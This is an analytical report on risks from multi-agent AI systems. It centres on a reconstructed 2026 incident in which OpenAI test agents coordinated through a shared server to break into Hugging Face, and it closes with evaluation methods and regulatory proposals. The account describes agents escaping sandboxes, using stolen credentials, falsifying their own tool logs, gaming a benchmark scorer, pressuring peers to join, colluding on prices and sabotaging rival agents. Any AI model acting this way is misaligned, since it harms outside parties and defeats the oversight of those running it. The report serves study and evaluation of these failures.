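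Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, makes a similar argument about markets. He expects agents to negotiate prices, make bookings and decide which job applications reach a shortlist, mostly without a person seeing the exchange. He calls the question of whether a single model behaves well "the wrong size" for that world. In Harvard Magazine's *Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says*, Joshua Joseph, a scientist at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, worries about swarms of agents that each pose little risk and become harmful only collectively and over time. To stop them, someone would have to trace the harm to particular agents, find the computers they run on, and have the power to switch those computers off.

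Sceptics reply that most of this is familiar. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* argues that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit, and that the remedies are less novel than either side of the debate suggests. The essay claims no special knowledge of AI and draws on work on environmental risks, but *Agents of Chaos* partly supports its argument. The agents in that paper had no restrictions on their tools and could rewrite their own instructions, and some had full administrator rights. Many of the failures have ordinary fixes. The owner could have made the saved rules read-only, identified people by their permanent account numbers instead of their display names, and limited how often two agents could reply to each other.

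*When “Agentic” Goes Rogue* (2026), a blog post, also blames the way developers build these systems. It responds to *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), a paper in the journal Science which warns that such swarms could manipulate public opinion on a large scale. The post argues that the danger comes from launching many loosely controlled agents and expecting them to coordinate by themselves. It concludes that much of the answer already exists in research on explicit ways to coordinate software agents, which began decades before language models existed. That research should help a company that wants to control its own agents, though it won't restrain someone who builds a swarm to deceive voters.

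Some researchers see groups of agents as part of the solution. In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues argue for systems of many agents with limited resources, as a complement to making single systems larger. If each agent can do only a little, a failure in one may do less damage, and others may catch it, as Doug caught Mira's mistake. This argument has a limit because small permissions can add up, as they did with the shop's refunds.

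Shapira and colleagues call a failure contingent if better engineering would probably remove it, and fundamental if removing it may require a different kind of system. They consider prompt injection fundamental. Permissions can limit what a misled agent does, but they don't stop it from being misled or from passing on the injected message. But a single agent has this weakness too, so it is a reason for better models and tighter permissions more than for a new field.

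The sceptics are therefore mostly right about systems with one owner. That owner can set a shared spending limit, keep a common log, and decide which agents may read one another's messages. These measures are familiar, but the owner has to apply them to the whole system, and testing each agent alone won't show which ones are missing.

Their argument is weaker when the agents belong to different companies. Nobody can then impose a shared limit or read all the logs, and neither measure would stop tacit collusion anyway, since it requires no broken rule or message. Economists and competition authorities have long studied such problems, so even this isn't wholly new, but their tools were designed for companies whose managers can be questioned about why they set a price. Baronchelli expects that a few large platforms will each govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes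 between them. If two platforms' agents learned not to undercut each other, a customer who overpaid could complain to either platform, and each could truthfully answer that its own agent had followed the rules.

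## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

OpenAI owned all the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so it could have set limits for the whole group and kept a common log. But it ran them as separate tests and did not intend them to communicate. OpenAI published a technical report on the attack on 26 August 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day, reconstructs the attack from about 1,300 agents' records and a copy of their messages. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which tests AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

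### From a note in May to an attack in July

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. Its test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known weakness that it must use to obtain a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment without direct internet access. But the agents shared a server for installing software packages, and they could leave text on it for others to read.

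Agents had been doing this since the spring. In May, during training, an agent left a note on the server asking others to upload a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff found, after a security alert, that agents were using the server to exchange messages and reach other systems, but the staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop. The agents' activity crashed the server on 4 July. OpenAI replaced the server, which erased the messages. It also blocked the weakness that had given agents administrator access, and resumed testing on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

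| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | An agent starts a new message board, and more than 50 others join within hours |
| 9 July | Agents confirm a way to work out the flag for any task |
| 10 July | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials exposed online and posts them |
| 11 July, early morning | The same agent finds a way to read files on a Hugging Face server |
| 11 July, afternoon | Another agent gets a Hugging Face server to run its commands |
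| 12 July | Many agents stop at once, including the attack's main coordinators, for reasons the investigators could not establish |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out the remaining agents |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the attack to its own agents |

By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the board. The attackers ran commands on 41 of the server workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private collections of code. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol.

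Hugging Face could tell that AI agents were responsible but not whose they were. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and still did not know which model was behind them. OpenAI linked one of its models to the breach only after an alert about its own systems on 19 July.

### Why agents with the answers kept going

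The agents had a way to work out their flags two days before the attack began. They did not submit them, because they had read the paper on ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would check how each agent had obtained its flag. OpenAI's version had no such check, so submitting those flags would have been enough to pass. Their mistake was reasonable. A commenter on the investigation's page on the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, points out that the benchmark's public code does penalise flags obtained in unintended ways.

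Agents therefore looked for ways to make their results appear legitimate, and some falsified parts of the records of their own actions. Others turned to Hugging Face, hoping it held records of earlier test runs that might reveal how the scorer worked.

Wijk and colleagues had a model label the reasons 100 agents gave in their reasoning for joining the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

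| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other runs | 89 |
| Obtaining credentials or infrastructure for shared use | 66 |
| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
| Following an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program it had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

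The scorer was the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or records were the main motive for about 30%. OpenAI's report puts more weight on the search for solutions. Which motive was stronger affects how much reason the agents had to cooperate, because a solution helps only agents with the same task, while knowledge of the scorer would have helped them all. But the two motives overlap, since an agent might want old records for either purpose. Wijk and colleagues also did not have time to check the labels closely.

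### How the agents organised themselves

The agent that started the board had concluded that its task was impossible. About ten hours after it started the board, a second agent with the same task introduced itself and mentioned it had a much larger budget left. The first agent sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects so that the second agent could take over the research.

The successor divided the work into several lines of research and sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, some of which passed parts of their work on to others. Nine of the 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random had received work that traced back to the successor. The successor's share of all assignments fell from about 20% on 9 July to about 5% two days later, as other coordinators became active. During the attack, agents specialised in different parts of Hugging Face's systems, and at least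 two others took on the job of assigning them. The July agents had no single manager, and in Wang and colleagues' forum experiments one agent rarely gave most of the instructions either. But the July agents had more tasks to divide and far more agents to do them.

The agents also developed rules for sharing files and equipment. An agent could announce a "hold" to stop others from changing something, or ask for objections before it acted. In one case, a file disappeared, and its owner, the only agent supposed to change it, did not answer. A teammate looked up how long agents had waited in an earlier case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked it. Other agents used the same rules badly. One gave others on the board about 40 seconds to object to a risky step, then went ahead when nobody replied.

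Some agents gave up their own runs to get information for the group. The scorer ran only after an agent submitted its answer and stopped, so no agent could observe its own scoring. Agents near the end of their budgets therefore left small programs behind to report on the scorer, at the risk of spoiling their own results. Coordinators appointed recruiters to find agents willing to do this. One recruited agent agreed to a test that would probably have ended its chance of passing, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its word because the result could save hundreds of others. The recruited agent's reasoning shows that it gave in, though Wijk and colleagues did not confirm that it carried out the test.

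These decisions were less selfless than they look. Many of the agents wrongly believed they had already disqualified themselves by seeing their flag too early, so they thought they had little to lose. The agent that had first proposed the reporting programs removed its own program when it was about to submit its answer, because it judged the risk to its score too high.

Few agents refused to take part in the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when it began, more than 90% joined. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and took no part. A second avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. Another asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, but dropped the idea after an agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials objected that this would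 be manipulation. A search of all the records found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none did.

### What the message board added

Wijk and colleagues believe that the group reached several goals that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. The experiments on the scorer are the clearest example. An agent cannot learn anything after it stops, so neither a single agent nor a thousand agents without a shared channel could have used the results of those programs. This is a real gain from coordination, but it concerns the test's scorer, not the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues also caution that the agents never found a general way past the scorer, and that it is hard to tell how much of their coordination helped and how much distracted them.

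In the attack itself, several agents built on one another's work. On 9 July, the founder of the board suggested looking for Hugging Face credentials. A second agent found some about a day later, and 19 hours after that it found a way to read files. A third agent was running commands on the servers 11 hours later. This resembles Park and colleagues' account of sharing, in which the group completes each step as soon as its fastest member does. But one agent supplied both the credentials and the first way in, and OpenAI's report at one point attributes the main chain of the break-in to "an instance" of the research model, so it isn't clear that the first break-in needed a group.

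Numbers alone could have produced a first break-in. Suppose one agent in 500 could have found a way in by itself. Among 1,200 agents that never communicated, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{500}\right)^{1200}\approx 91\%.$$

On average, however, only two or three agents would have got in. There were about 700 attackers rather than a few because of the board. After the second agent's discovery, another agent reproduced it and posted the method there, and hundreds of agents were using it within hours. Less than 13 hours after the agents first ran a command on one Hugging Face worker, they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines.

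The board may also have made an attack more likely by spreading the agents' mistaken belief that the scorer was strict. The founder told its successor this, and agents warned newcomers not to look at the flags. An agent working alone might have tried its flag, passed and stopped. But it could also have read the paper and reached the same wrong conclusion, so this effect is plausible but not established.

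### Agents that broke out on their own

OpenAI's report describes several cases before the attack in which a single agent went beyond its limits without any reported help. On 8 May, an agent without internet access needed online documents to fill in a spreadsheet, so it tried to get out through the package server, but failed. Five days later, an agent with internet access used a stranger's exposed credentials to search Hugging Face for a missing file. In another training task, an agent had to give a post a particular time, but the website had no way to set one. The agent gained full administrator rights on its test machine and changed the time itself.

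Some of the July break-outs did not depend on the group either. OpenAI says that on 9 July two agents independently gained full control of the machines that hosted their sandboxes, and one of them then reached the internet. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic's agents had also escaped sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and that METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies.

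These cases show that an agent can leave a sandbox or misuse someone else's credentials without a swarm. They are weaker evidence about the rest of the July attack, because none of OpenAI's earlier cases involved taking over part of another company's servers, and the agents had different tasks, permissions and budgets. Wijk and colleagues point out that some of the agents in incidents at other companies also improvised message boards, so not all of those incidents count as single-agent cases.

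### Two explanations and an experiment to separate them

One explanation is that a capable model was given impossible tasks and was poorly contained. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents that could reason for longer were also more likely to end up on the board. After the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and framework it uses in its products could cut attempts to break into infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. It also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Both results come from OpenAI, and the first is preliminary, but they suggest that ordinary precautions would have made a large difference.

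The other explanation is that the group changed what its members were willing to do. OpenAI lists messages between agents as one cause of the incident, along with the impossible tasks and the model's persistence. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Training to cooperate may have made the agents more receptive to each other's requests. OpenAI also found that agents had learned during training to use improvised channels even when it had given them no collaboration tool.

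The participation rate of more than 90% is only weak evidence for the second explanation, because most agents on the board were already looking for ways to cheat and an average agent might have behaved differently. The timing of the attack also suggests a cause other than peer pressure. Agents had been asking on the board for test material from Hugging Face since 8 July, but only about 20% were taking part in the attack when one of them confirmed that the first method worked. Participation then rose rapidly. The agents now had a working method, and a lone agent given the same method might have used it too.

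Researchers could separate these effects by repeating the tests with a simulated Hugging Face and no connection to real systems. They would randomly assign identical agents to four conditions, with the same tasks, permissions and budgets.

| Condition | What each agent can read | What frequent attacks would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | Nothing from other agents | The model attacks without a group |
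| Alone, with the method | A plain description of a way in | A working method is enough |
| Posts without the method | Messages from agents that say they have joined | Other agents' example is enough |
| Live board | Everything, with the chance to reply | One or more of these effects, or the exchange itself |

If 5% of agents attacked when alone, 80% when given the method, and 85% when on a live board, most of the board's effect would come from the information it carried. If the method alone raised the rate only to 10%, the presence of other agents would matter much more. The researchers should count attempts as well as successes, because agents that see only the posts still have to find their own way in. They should also record how long each group takes to first break in, because the participation rate can't show whether 1,200 communicating agents get in sooner than 1,200 separate ones.

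Outsiders can't run this experiment on the main model. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it, and told the investigators that even its own researchers had no access. The experiment could use GPT-5.6 Sol instead, but that model accounted for only about 5% of the agents and may respond differently to requests from other agents.

### What the investigators could not examine

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. The agreed period formally began on 26 June, but almost all the records they received date from 7 July or later. Their seven questions covered what the agents did and why. The agreement excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether it belonged to a wider pattern,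 and how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. The investigators did not check the claims in OpenAI's report, which they did not see before it came out.

Wijk and colleagues estimate that their records for that period cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The volume was a bigger problem, since many of the records ran to millions of tokens. They gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record they were reading. In one case, the analysis did not make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as routine testing. Wijk and colleagues did not catch the model lying, but they can't rule it out. The order of the main events is more certain than the figures for motives, because messages,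 records and OpenAI's own timeline all support it.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report, and it limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, and they state that the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. Some readers on LessWrong still object to calling the investigation independent, because OpenAI decided what the investigators could see and could refuse them access next time.

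The most important events of the restricted period happened on 19 July, when agents running on a different unreleased model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left on the package server. They used these to regain administrator access, while other agents gained control of a group of OpenAI's own machines. If OpenAI's account is right, the first group's discoveries were still helping other agents six days after Hugging Face had shut that group out. No outside investigator has published an examination of those records.

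## How evaluators should test a multi-agent system

OpenAI set up its July tests to measure what individual agents could do, but agents on the message board got help from hundreds of others, so their scores measured neither a single agent's ability nor that of a team anyone had designed. To find out what a group adds, an evaluator has to decide beforehand which agents may affect one another, and check during the test that no others do.

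### The procedure

These steps separate the effect of coordination from the effects of extra attempts, money and time.

1. Fix the task, the model, the scoring and the permissions. The single agent gets every permission that any member of the team has.
2. Run one agent alone, with one team member's budget in some runs and the whole team's budget in others.
3. Run *N* agents that cannot communicate, each in its own copy of the environment, and keep the best result.
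4. Run *N* agents that can communicate, with the same total budget as in step 3.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with different numbers of agents and different time limits.
6. Run every version many times, and report the spread of the results as well as the average.

The comparison is valid only if evaluators score every version with the same system. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) uses the same task format, record-keeping, access checks and completion scores for its single-agent baseline as for its multi-agent tests. Scores for how agents share information are meaningless for a single agent, so the paper marks them as not applicable. Recording them as zero would make the single agent look safer for a reason unrelated to its behaviour.

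The evaluator also has to select the final answer in the same way for the team and the separate agents. If the evaluator uses the official scores to pick the best of ten separate answers, while the team has to choose its own final answer, the separate agents get help that the team lacks. One solution is to have another agent choose among the ten answers without seeing their scores.

Park and colleagues carried out most of this procedure on SB26, another ARC-AGI-3 puzzle game. Teams of five completed the last level in 15% of trials. The best of five separate agents did so in about 8%, and a single agent with five times the usual allowance of actions never did. But as in LP85, the team did worse than a single agent when its members had to share one agent's allowance. An evaluator who tested only the smaller allowance would have concluded that teams did not help in this game.

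Testing only one team size can mislead evaluators in the same way. On all four tasks where Wang and colleagues ran very large teams, a team of 100 scored lower than a team of 64. When they divided 100 agents into teams, ten teams of ten did best on three of the tasks, and two teams of 50 did best on the fourth, graph node classification. Testing only a single team of 100 would have understated what 100 agents could do.

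### An illustrative case

A hypothetical company sells agents that test whether a customer's network is secure. An evaluator measures how often the agents break into one practice network. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Version | Total tokens | Hours | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with one member's budget | 1 million | 2 | 10% |
| One agent with the whole budget | 10 million | 20 | 30% |
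| Ten agents without communication | 10 million | 2 | 65% |
| Ten agents with communication | 10 million | 2 | 80% |

The team succeeds 70 percentage points more often than one agent with an ordinary budget. Of those points, 55 come from more attempts and 15 from coordination.

A customer can expect a single short run to succeed 10% of the time. A 20-hour run succeeds 30% of the time, while starting ten copies of the short run raises the success rate to 65% and needs no software for passing messages. The developer then has to decide whether another 15 points justify building and supervising a team. They might, since the team fails 20% of the time instead of 35%.

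If a regulator requires extra safeguards for any model that can break into this network at least half the time, the single agent is well below the threshold and the ten separate agents are above it. Blocking communication would remove only the last 15 percentage points, leaving the success rate above the threshold. The regulator would do better to limit who can run the model many times. If the separate agents had succeeded only 12% of the time, almost all of the team's advantage would have come from coordination, and controlling the agents' messages would matter much more.

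The 65% comes from the best-of-*N* formula, which applies to one task at a time. If the test had covered ten different networks, a 10% average could mean that an agent always broke into one and never into the other nine. Ten copies would then do no better than one, so the evaluator has to calculate the best-of-*N* rate for each network separately and average the results.

This doesn't require a new set of runs for every *N*. If *s* out of *L* separate runs on a task succeeded, the chance that *N* of them picked at random include a success is

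$$1-\binom{L-s}{N}\Big/\binom{L}{N}.$$

This is the pass-or-fail version of the method that Wang and colleagues use for scores. With 10 successes in 100 runs, it gives a 67% chance that at least one of ten agents succeeds. This is slightly higher than the 65% from sampling with replacement, because the method never picks the same run twice.

### What counts as the same budget

A team can easily get a larger budget by accident, for instance if each agent has its own allowance. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) prevents this by counting all the tokens that a system's agents write during a task in one total.

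A count of written tokens still leaves out what the agents read. If ten agents each read the same 100,000-token manual, they read 900,000 more tokens than a single agent would. If reading a token costs a fifth as much as writing one, the count omits the equivalent of 180,000 written tokens. An evaluator who can match the team and the single agent on only one measure should still report all of them: tokens read, tokens written, money and hours. A result is more convincing if it holds under more than one definition of the budget. In *At Equal Inference Cost*, for example, the team had no clear advantage under either of two budgets.

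Run times are hard to compare because busy servers slow some runs down. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 therefore calculates time instead of measuring it. It divides the tokens each agent reads and writes by fixed speeds, adds the time the agent's tools took, and uses the total for the slowest agent. If one agent works for ten minutes and then hands over to a second, which also works for ten minutes, the job takes twenty minutes, but this method gives ten unless the second agent's wait counts as tool time.

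### The strongest team a misuser could afford

A dangerous-capability test estimates what a model could do for someone who wants to cause harm. That person can choose how to arrange the agents, so testing a weak arrangement shows little about the danger. The evaluator should set several budgets, such as $100, $10,000 and $1 million, and try different ways to spend each one, including one long run, many separate agents, several small teams, and a strong model that directs cheaper ones. The evaluator should judge the danger by the best result at each budget.

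When an evaluator tries several arrangements, the one that scores best may have been partly lucky, so the evaluator should test it again on new tasks. The budgets also need a margin, because prices fall. If the price of the work halved every year, a team that costs $8,000 today would cost $1,000 in three years, when the released model might still be in use.

Refusals can also hide an ability. Anthropic tested whether Opus 5 could run an influence campaign by itself, using both the finished model and a version without safeguards. The finished model refused. The version without safeguards tried, but performed well below the level an autonomous campaign would need. A fuller test would give that version a team, since a campaign that imitates public opinion needs many accounts that support one another. Schroeder and colleagues propose realistic simulations of such swarms before elections and standard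 tests of how persuasive each model is.

### What agents do when nobody asks

A propensity test checks whether agents do harmful things without being told to. It has to cover the whole system, because an agent may behave differently depending on what other agents tell it or do to it.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) calls a property "compositional" if a system has it whenever every agent in the system has it. "Never opens the salary file" is compositional, because if no agent opens the file, the system doesn't either. "Never pays more than $100 on an order" isn't, as the shop's three refunds showed. Even a compositional property is hard to establish for a single agent, because the tester would have to know that the property holds no matter what messages the agent receives.

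An evaluator can test only a sample of the situations a multi-agent system could face, so the choice of situations matters a great deal. By the paper's reasoning, if each agent can be in at most *S* states, checking a system of *n* agents can take up to *S*ⁿ steps. With only 1,000 states per agent, checking ten agents could take up to 10³⁰ steps.

Tests should include agents with conflicting goals. In an August 2026 experiment, Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. None of them knew about the others at first. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that kept shutting down their rivals' programs, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work. Testing a single agent on the same task could not have revealed these attacks,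 because it would have had no rivals.

Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, while most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. But even the Mythos models often locked the other agents out before making peace. A test that recorded only how each episode ended would have missed those attacks, so evaluators should also count harmful actions during each episode.

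The test also has to include communication channels that nobody planned. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents that set prices in a market kept colluding after the researchers removed every direct way to communicate, matching one another's prices to the penny through a public list of offers. A tester who looked only for messages would have treated these agents as independent.

Before a test, the evaluator should list every place where one agent can leave something that another can find, such as shared files, software caches and job queues. To catch channels missing from the list, the evaluator can plant a different random code word in each agent's environment. If agent 7's code word turns up in agent 12's context, a channel connects them. Code words won't reveal signals sent through prices or timing, so for those the evaluator needs the version from step 3, in which each agent has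 its own copy of everything.

A low rate of misbehavior per action can still mean many incidents in a large system. While monitoring Opus 5's use inside the company, Anthropic found attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to gain illegitimate access to a service, in fewer than 0.01% of the model's responses. At that rate, a thousand agents that each produce 200 responses could make as many as 20 such attempts. If one attempt works and the agent tells the others how, the rate measured beforehand no longer applies.

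### What evaluators do now

Anthropic includes multi-agent tests in its system cards, but mainly to measure performance. The Opus 5 card puts them in its capabilities chapter, and teams don't appear in any heading in its chapters on cyber, agentic safety and alignment. The tests in the later Opus 5.5 card varied team size and time, as described earlier, and this is part of step 5.

The Opus 5 card compares single agents with a team of equals that has a nominal lead, and with a lead agent that can start helpers. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, a team of ten scored 93.6%, 3.1 points above the best single agent. By Anthropic's calculation, the team was 5.9 times as fast as a single agent with a budget of 10 million tokens. But Anthropic doesn't report a result for ten agents working without messages, so the 3.1 points could come from coordination, more attempts, or both.

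The card's other multi-agent test is ProgramBench, which Samway and colleagues also used. A team of five agents reached a score of 0.6 in less than half the time a single agent needed. Each agent could use up to 1 million tokens, so the team's total limit was five times as high. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic reports a fairer baseline, in which one agent continued its own work through five episodes, each with up to 1 million tokens of fresh context. Its score rose from 83% after the first episode to 93% after the fifth. Many comparisons lack a solo run like this, but its scores can't be compared directly with the team's because the team tests used a pre-release configuration of the model without its safety filters.

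Agents with internet access can also find leaked answers to the test. Anthropic corrected its BrowseComp scores for Claude Opus 4.6 after improved checks found 11 questions that the multi-agent version had solved in unintended ways. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, the agents still got eight right, so the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. But a team that searches more pages is more likely to find a leak, so its results need at least as much checking as a single agent's.

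Outside organisations also test models before release. The UK AI Security Institute ran Opus 5 on cyber ranges, practice networks built for attacks, and did some of the alignment testing. METR tested Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. In the card for those two models, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low". It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, which suggests that its earlier tests had not prepared it for such incidents.

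METR's time horizons, the best-known measure of how long a task AI can complete, began in 2025 as measurements of single agents. A horizon expresses task length as the time a skilled person would need, regardless of how long the agents take. A team of agents would have a longer horizon than one agent if it completed longer tasks, but not if it only finished the same tasks ten times as fast. Time horizons can therefore show gains in ability but not gains in speed, which matter when defenders have a deadline.

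The best examples of tests for interaction come from research outside the release process. In one of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, and the decisive facts were split among them. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups running on Mythos 5 were right about 85% of the time, and groups on other models only 17% to 36%, which is worse than guessing. Comparing the groups with the single agent showed that the difficulty lay in sharing the facts.

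Other evaluators could adapt tests they already have. *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for multi-agent safety tests, starts from existing benchmarks, most of which were not designed to test teams or security. It divides one agent's abilities among several specialists, or puts agents with separate goals in a shared environment. For coding tasks, the tester can then add harmful requests, hidden instructions in files, agents that secretly insert security flaws, or collusion between agents.

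### Chance and the cost of large tests

In the illustrative case, 20 runs of each version would be too few to confirm the 15-point gap between 65% and 80%, because the margin of error would be about 27 points. The evaluator would need about 140 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At an assumed $5 per agent, 140 runs would cost $7,000 for a team of ten and $700,000 for a team of 1,000. Repeating OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run 140 times would cost more than $900 million, based on the earlier estimate of $6.5 million per run.

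An evaluator needs to run the whole system many times, because agents in the same run influence one another. A run in which 700 out of 1,000 agents break a rule is one observation of the system, not 1,000 independent observations. If one agent's message set off the violations, another run might have none. Detecting rare harms takes even more runs. When 100 runs of the whole system contain no serious accident, the true accident rate could still be as high as 3% of runs.

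Smaller teams take less compute to test, but a larger team may behave in ways that smaller ones don't. In the earlier example, 2% of readers obey a harmful message and pass it on. The message tends to die out when each agent has fewer than 50 readers and can spread widely above that, so a test with ten agents would show almost no spread. An evaluator should run many small tests and a few at full size, and look in the full-size tests for behaviour that never appeared in the small ones.

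### Tracing an outcome to one agent

After an accident, investigators may want to know which agent caused it. Researchers call this problem failure attribution, and it is one of the three subjects of *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems. Investigators can repeat the run without one agent to see whether the accident still happens, but this test fails when two agents do the same thing. If both posted the same stolen password, the accident would still happen with either one removed, so each would appear harmless.

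Evaluators can save the state of the system at several points and restart it with and without a particular message. If the accident follows in 90% of restarts with the message and 20% without it, the message made the accident more likely, whichever agent wrote it. Removing every possible combination of agents would also work, but it would take more runs, because ten agents already have 1,023 combinations and each would need many runs. A regulator may not need either test, because the company that ran the agents is responsible for all of them.

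All of these methods depend on accurate records. Greenblatt, summarising the July investigation by METR and Redwood Research, reports that more than 7% of the records contained deliberately falsified tool results. In one record, an agent appeared to run a command that printed a word and then paused, but the result came back immediately with a different word. The falsified results were easy to spot because the agents were only testing the technique. Agents also tried to edit records afterwards, but the investigators saw no successful change to the original source of their data.

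The evaluator should keep records where the agents can't reach them, and have the framework and the machine that runs each command keep separate logs. If an agent falsified one log, it would no longer match the other. The evaluator should also check the logs during the test, since a corrupted record may be impossible to repair once the agents have stopped.

### When the system changes after the test

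A developer can make earlier test results unreliable without changing the system's model, by doubling the number of agents, letting workers message one another, or adding a tool. Cursor's change to its agents' instructions, for example, made them willing to edit code they would previously have left alone.

The test report should therefore describe the whole system: the model's version, the framework, the instructions, the permissions, the number of agents and every known channel between them. The developer could repeat a short set of tests after a small change, but should run a new propensity test of the whole system after adding a permission or channel.

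The company that makes the model can't do all of this testing, because its customers build their own frameworks. It can test the model in several strong frameworks and publish the conditions under which its results hold. A customer who goes beyond those conditions, such as by running 500 agents with a model tested in teams of ten, would have to test further.

### Whether rules should count agents

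The management scholar Tom Davenport would outlaw large swarms. Limiting the number of agents has advantages, because the chance of at least one accident, the speed of a possible attack and the number of actions people have to review all increase as a system grows. A limit would also apply before anyone had proved that a particular system was dangerous, which matters because a proper test of thousands of agents could cost millions of dollars.

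Such a limit would be hard to write, however. If the law allowed 100 agents, a company could run ten groups of 99 that left notes for one another on a public website, or run 100 at a time and replace each one as it finished. Counting every agent in a company would include a lot of ordinary office software. TechRadar's *Forget the AI apocalypse, businesses face a real risk in agent sprawl*, written by an executive at a software company, cites an estimate by the research firm Gartner that the average Fortune 500 company could have more than 150,000 agents by 2028. Counting only agents that affect one another would be fairer, but OpenAI's staff did not realise in July how many of theirs were doing so.

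A ban would also have the least effect on people who already intend to break the law. Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst argue in *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy* that bans cannot eliminate swarms that spread misinformation. They want social media platforms to look continuously for accounts whose behaviour is too coordinated to be coincidence. That approach does not depend on the operator admitting how many agents it has.

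The main alternative is to base rules on what agents have permission to do. Common Dreams' *Congress Should Regulate What AI Agents Can Do* argues that authority is easier to observe than intelligence, since a system either can or can't reach a protected database. An agent that summarises memos would face light rules. One that can log in to important systems, run code or spend money would need limited credentials, strict logs, human approval for important actions and a reliable way to shut it down. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) supports this approach, arguing that risks to people grow as users hand over more control. The approach is especially relevant to the armed forces. War on the Rocks' *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI* urges defence organisations to act before swarms enter chains of command.

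Rules based on permissions have weaknesses too. The July agents used credentials that nobody had given them, so a regulator who checked only their assigned permissions would have rated them as low-risk. Several agents' limited permissions can also combine to give the group broad access. A regulator would have to consider everything the agents can do together, including what they could reach if their sandbox failed.

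Rules can also depend on how much harm a system could do. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* describes a proposal to let the US government block a model's release if it risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. Independent evaluators would have to report such a risk within 72 hours, and a federal judge would decide. Such a rule targets the harms people fear, but it depends on the quality of the tests. In the illustrative case, an evaluator who ran only the single agent would have little to report.

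SC Media's *AI kill switch legislation proposed amid concerns over rogue agents* reports that the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, would require developers of advanced AI to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their systems and agents, with penalties of up to $20 million a day. The bill does not address how dangerous a particular system is. Experts cited in the article say a shutdown has to work on the whole system, not only the model.

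Agents' permissions and abilities are a better basis than their number for deciding which systems need rules, because they more directly affect what harm a system can do. The number of agents is still useful for deciding how much a company must prove. A shop with three refund agents might only have to show that they share a spending limit. A company with 1,000 agents that can run code and reach the internet might have to stop them all in front of an inspector and show that none starts again from files the others left behind.
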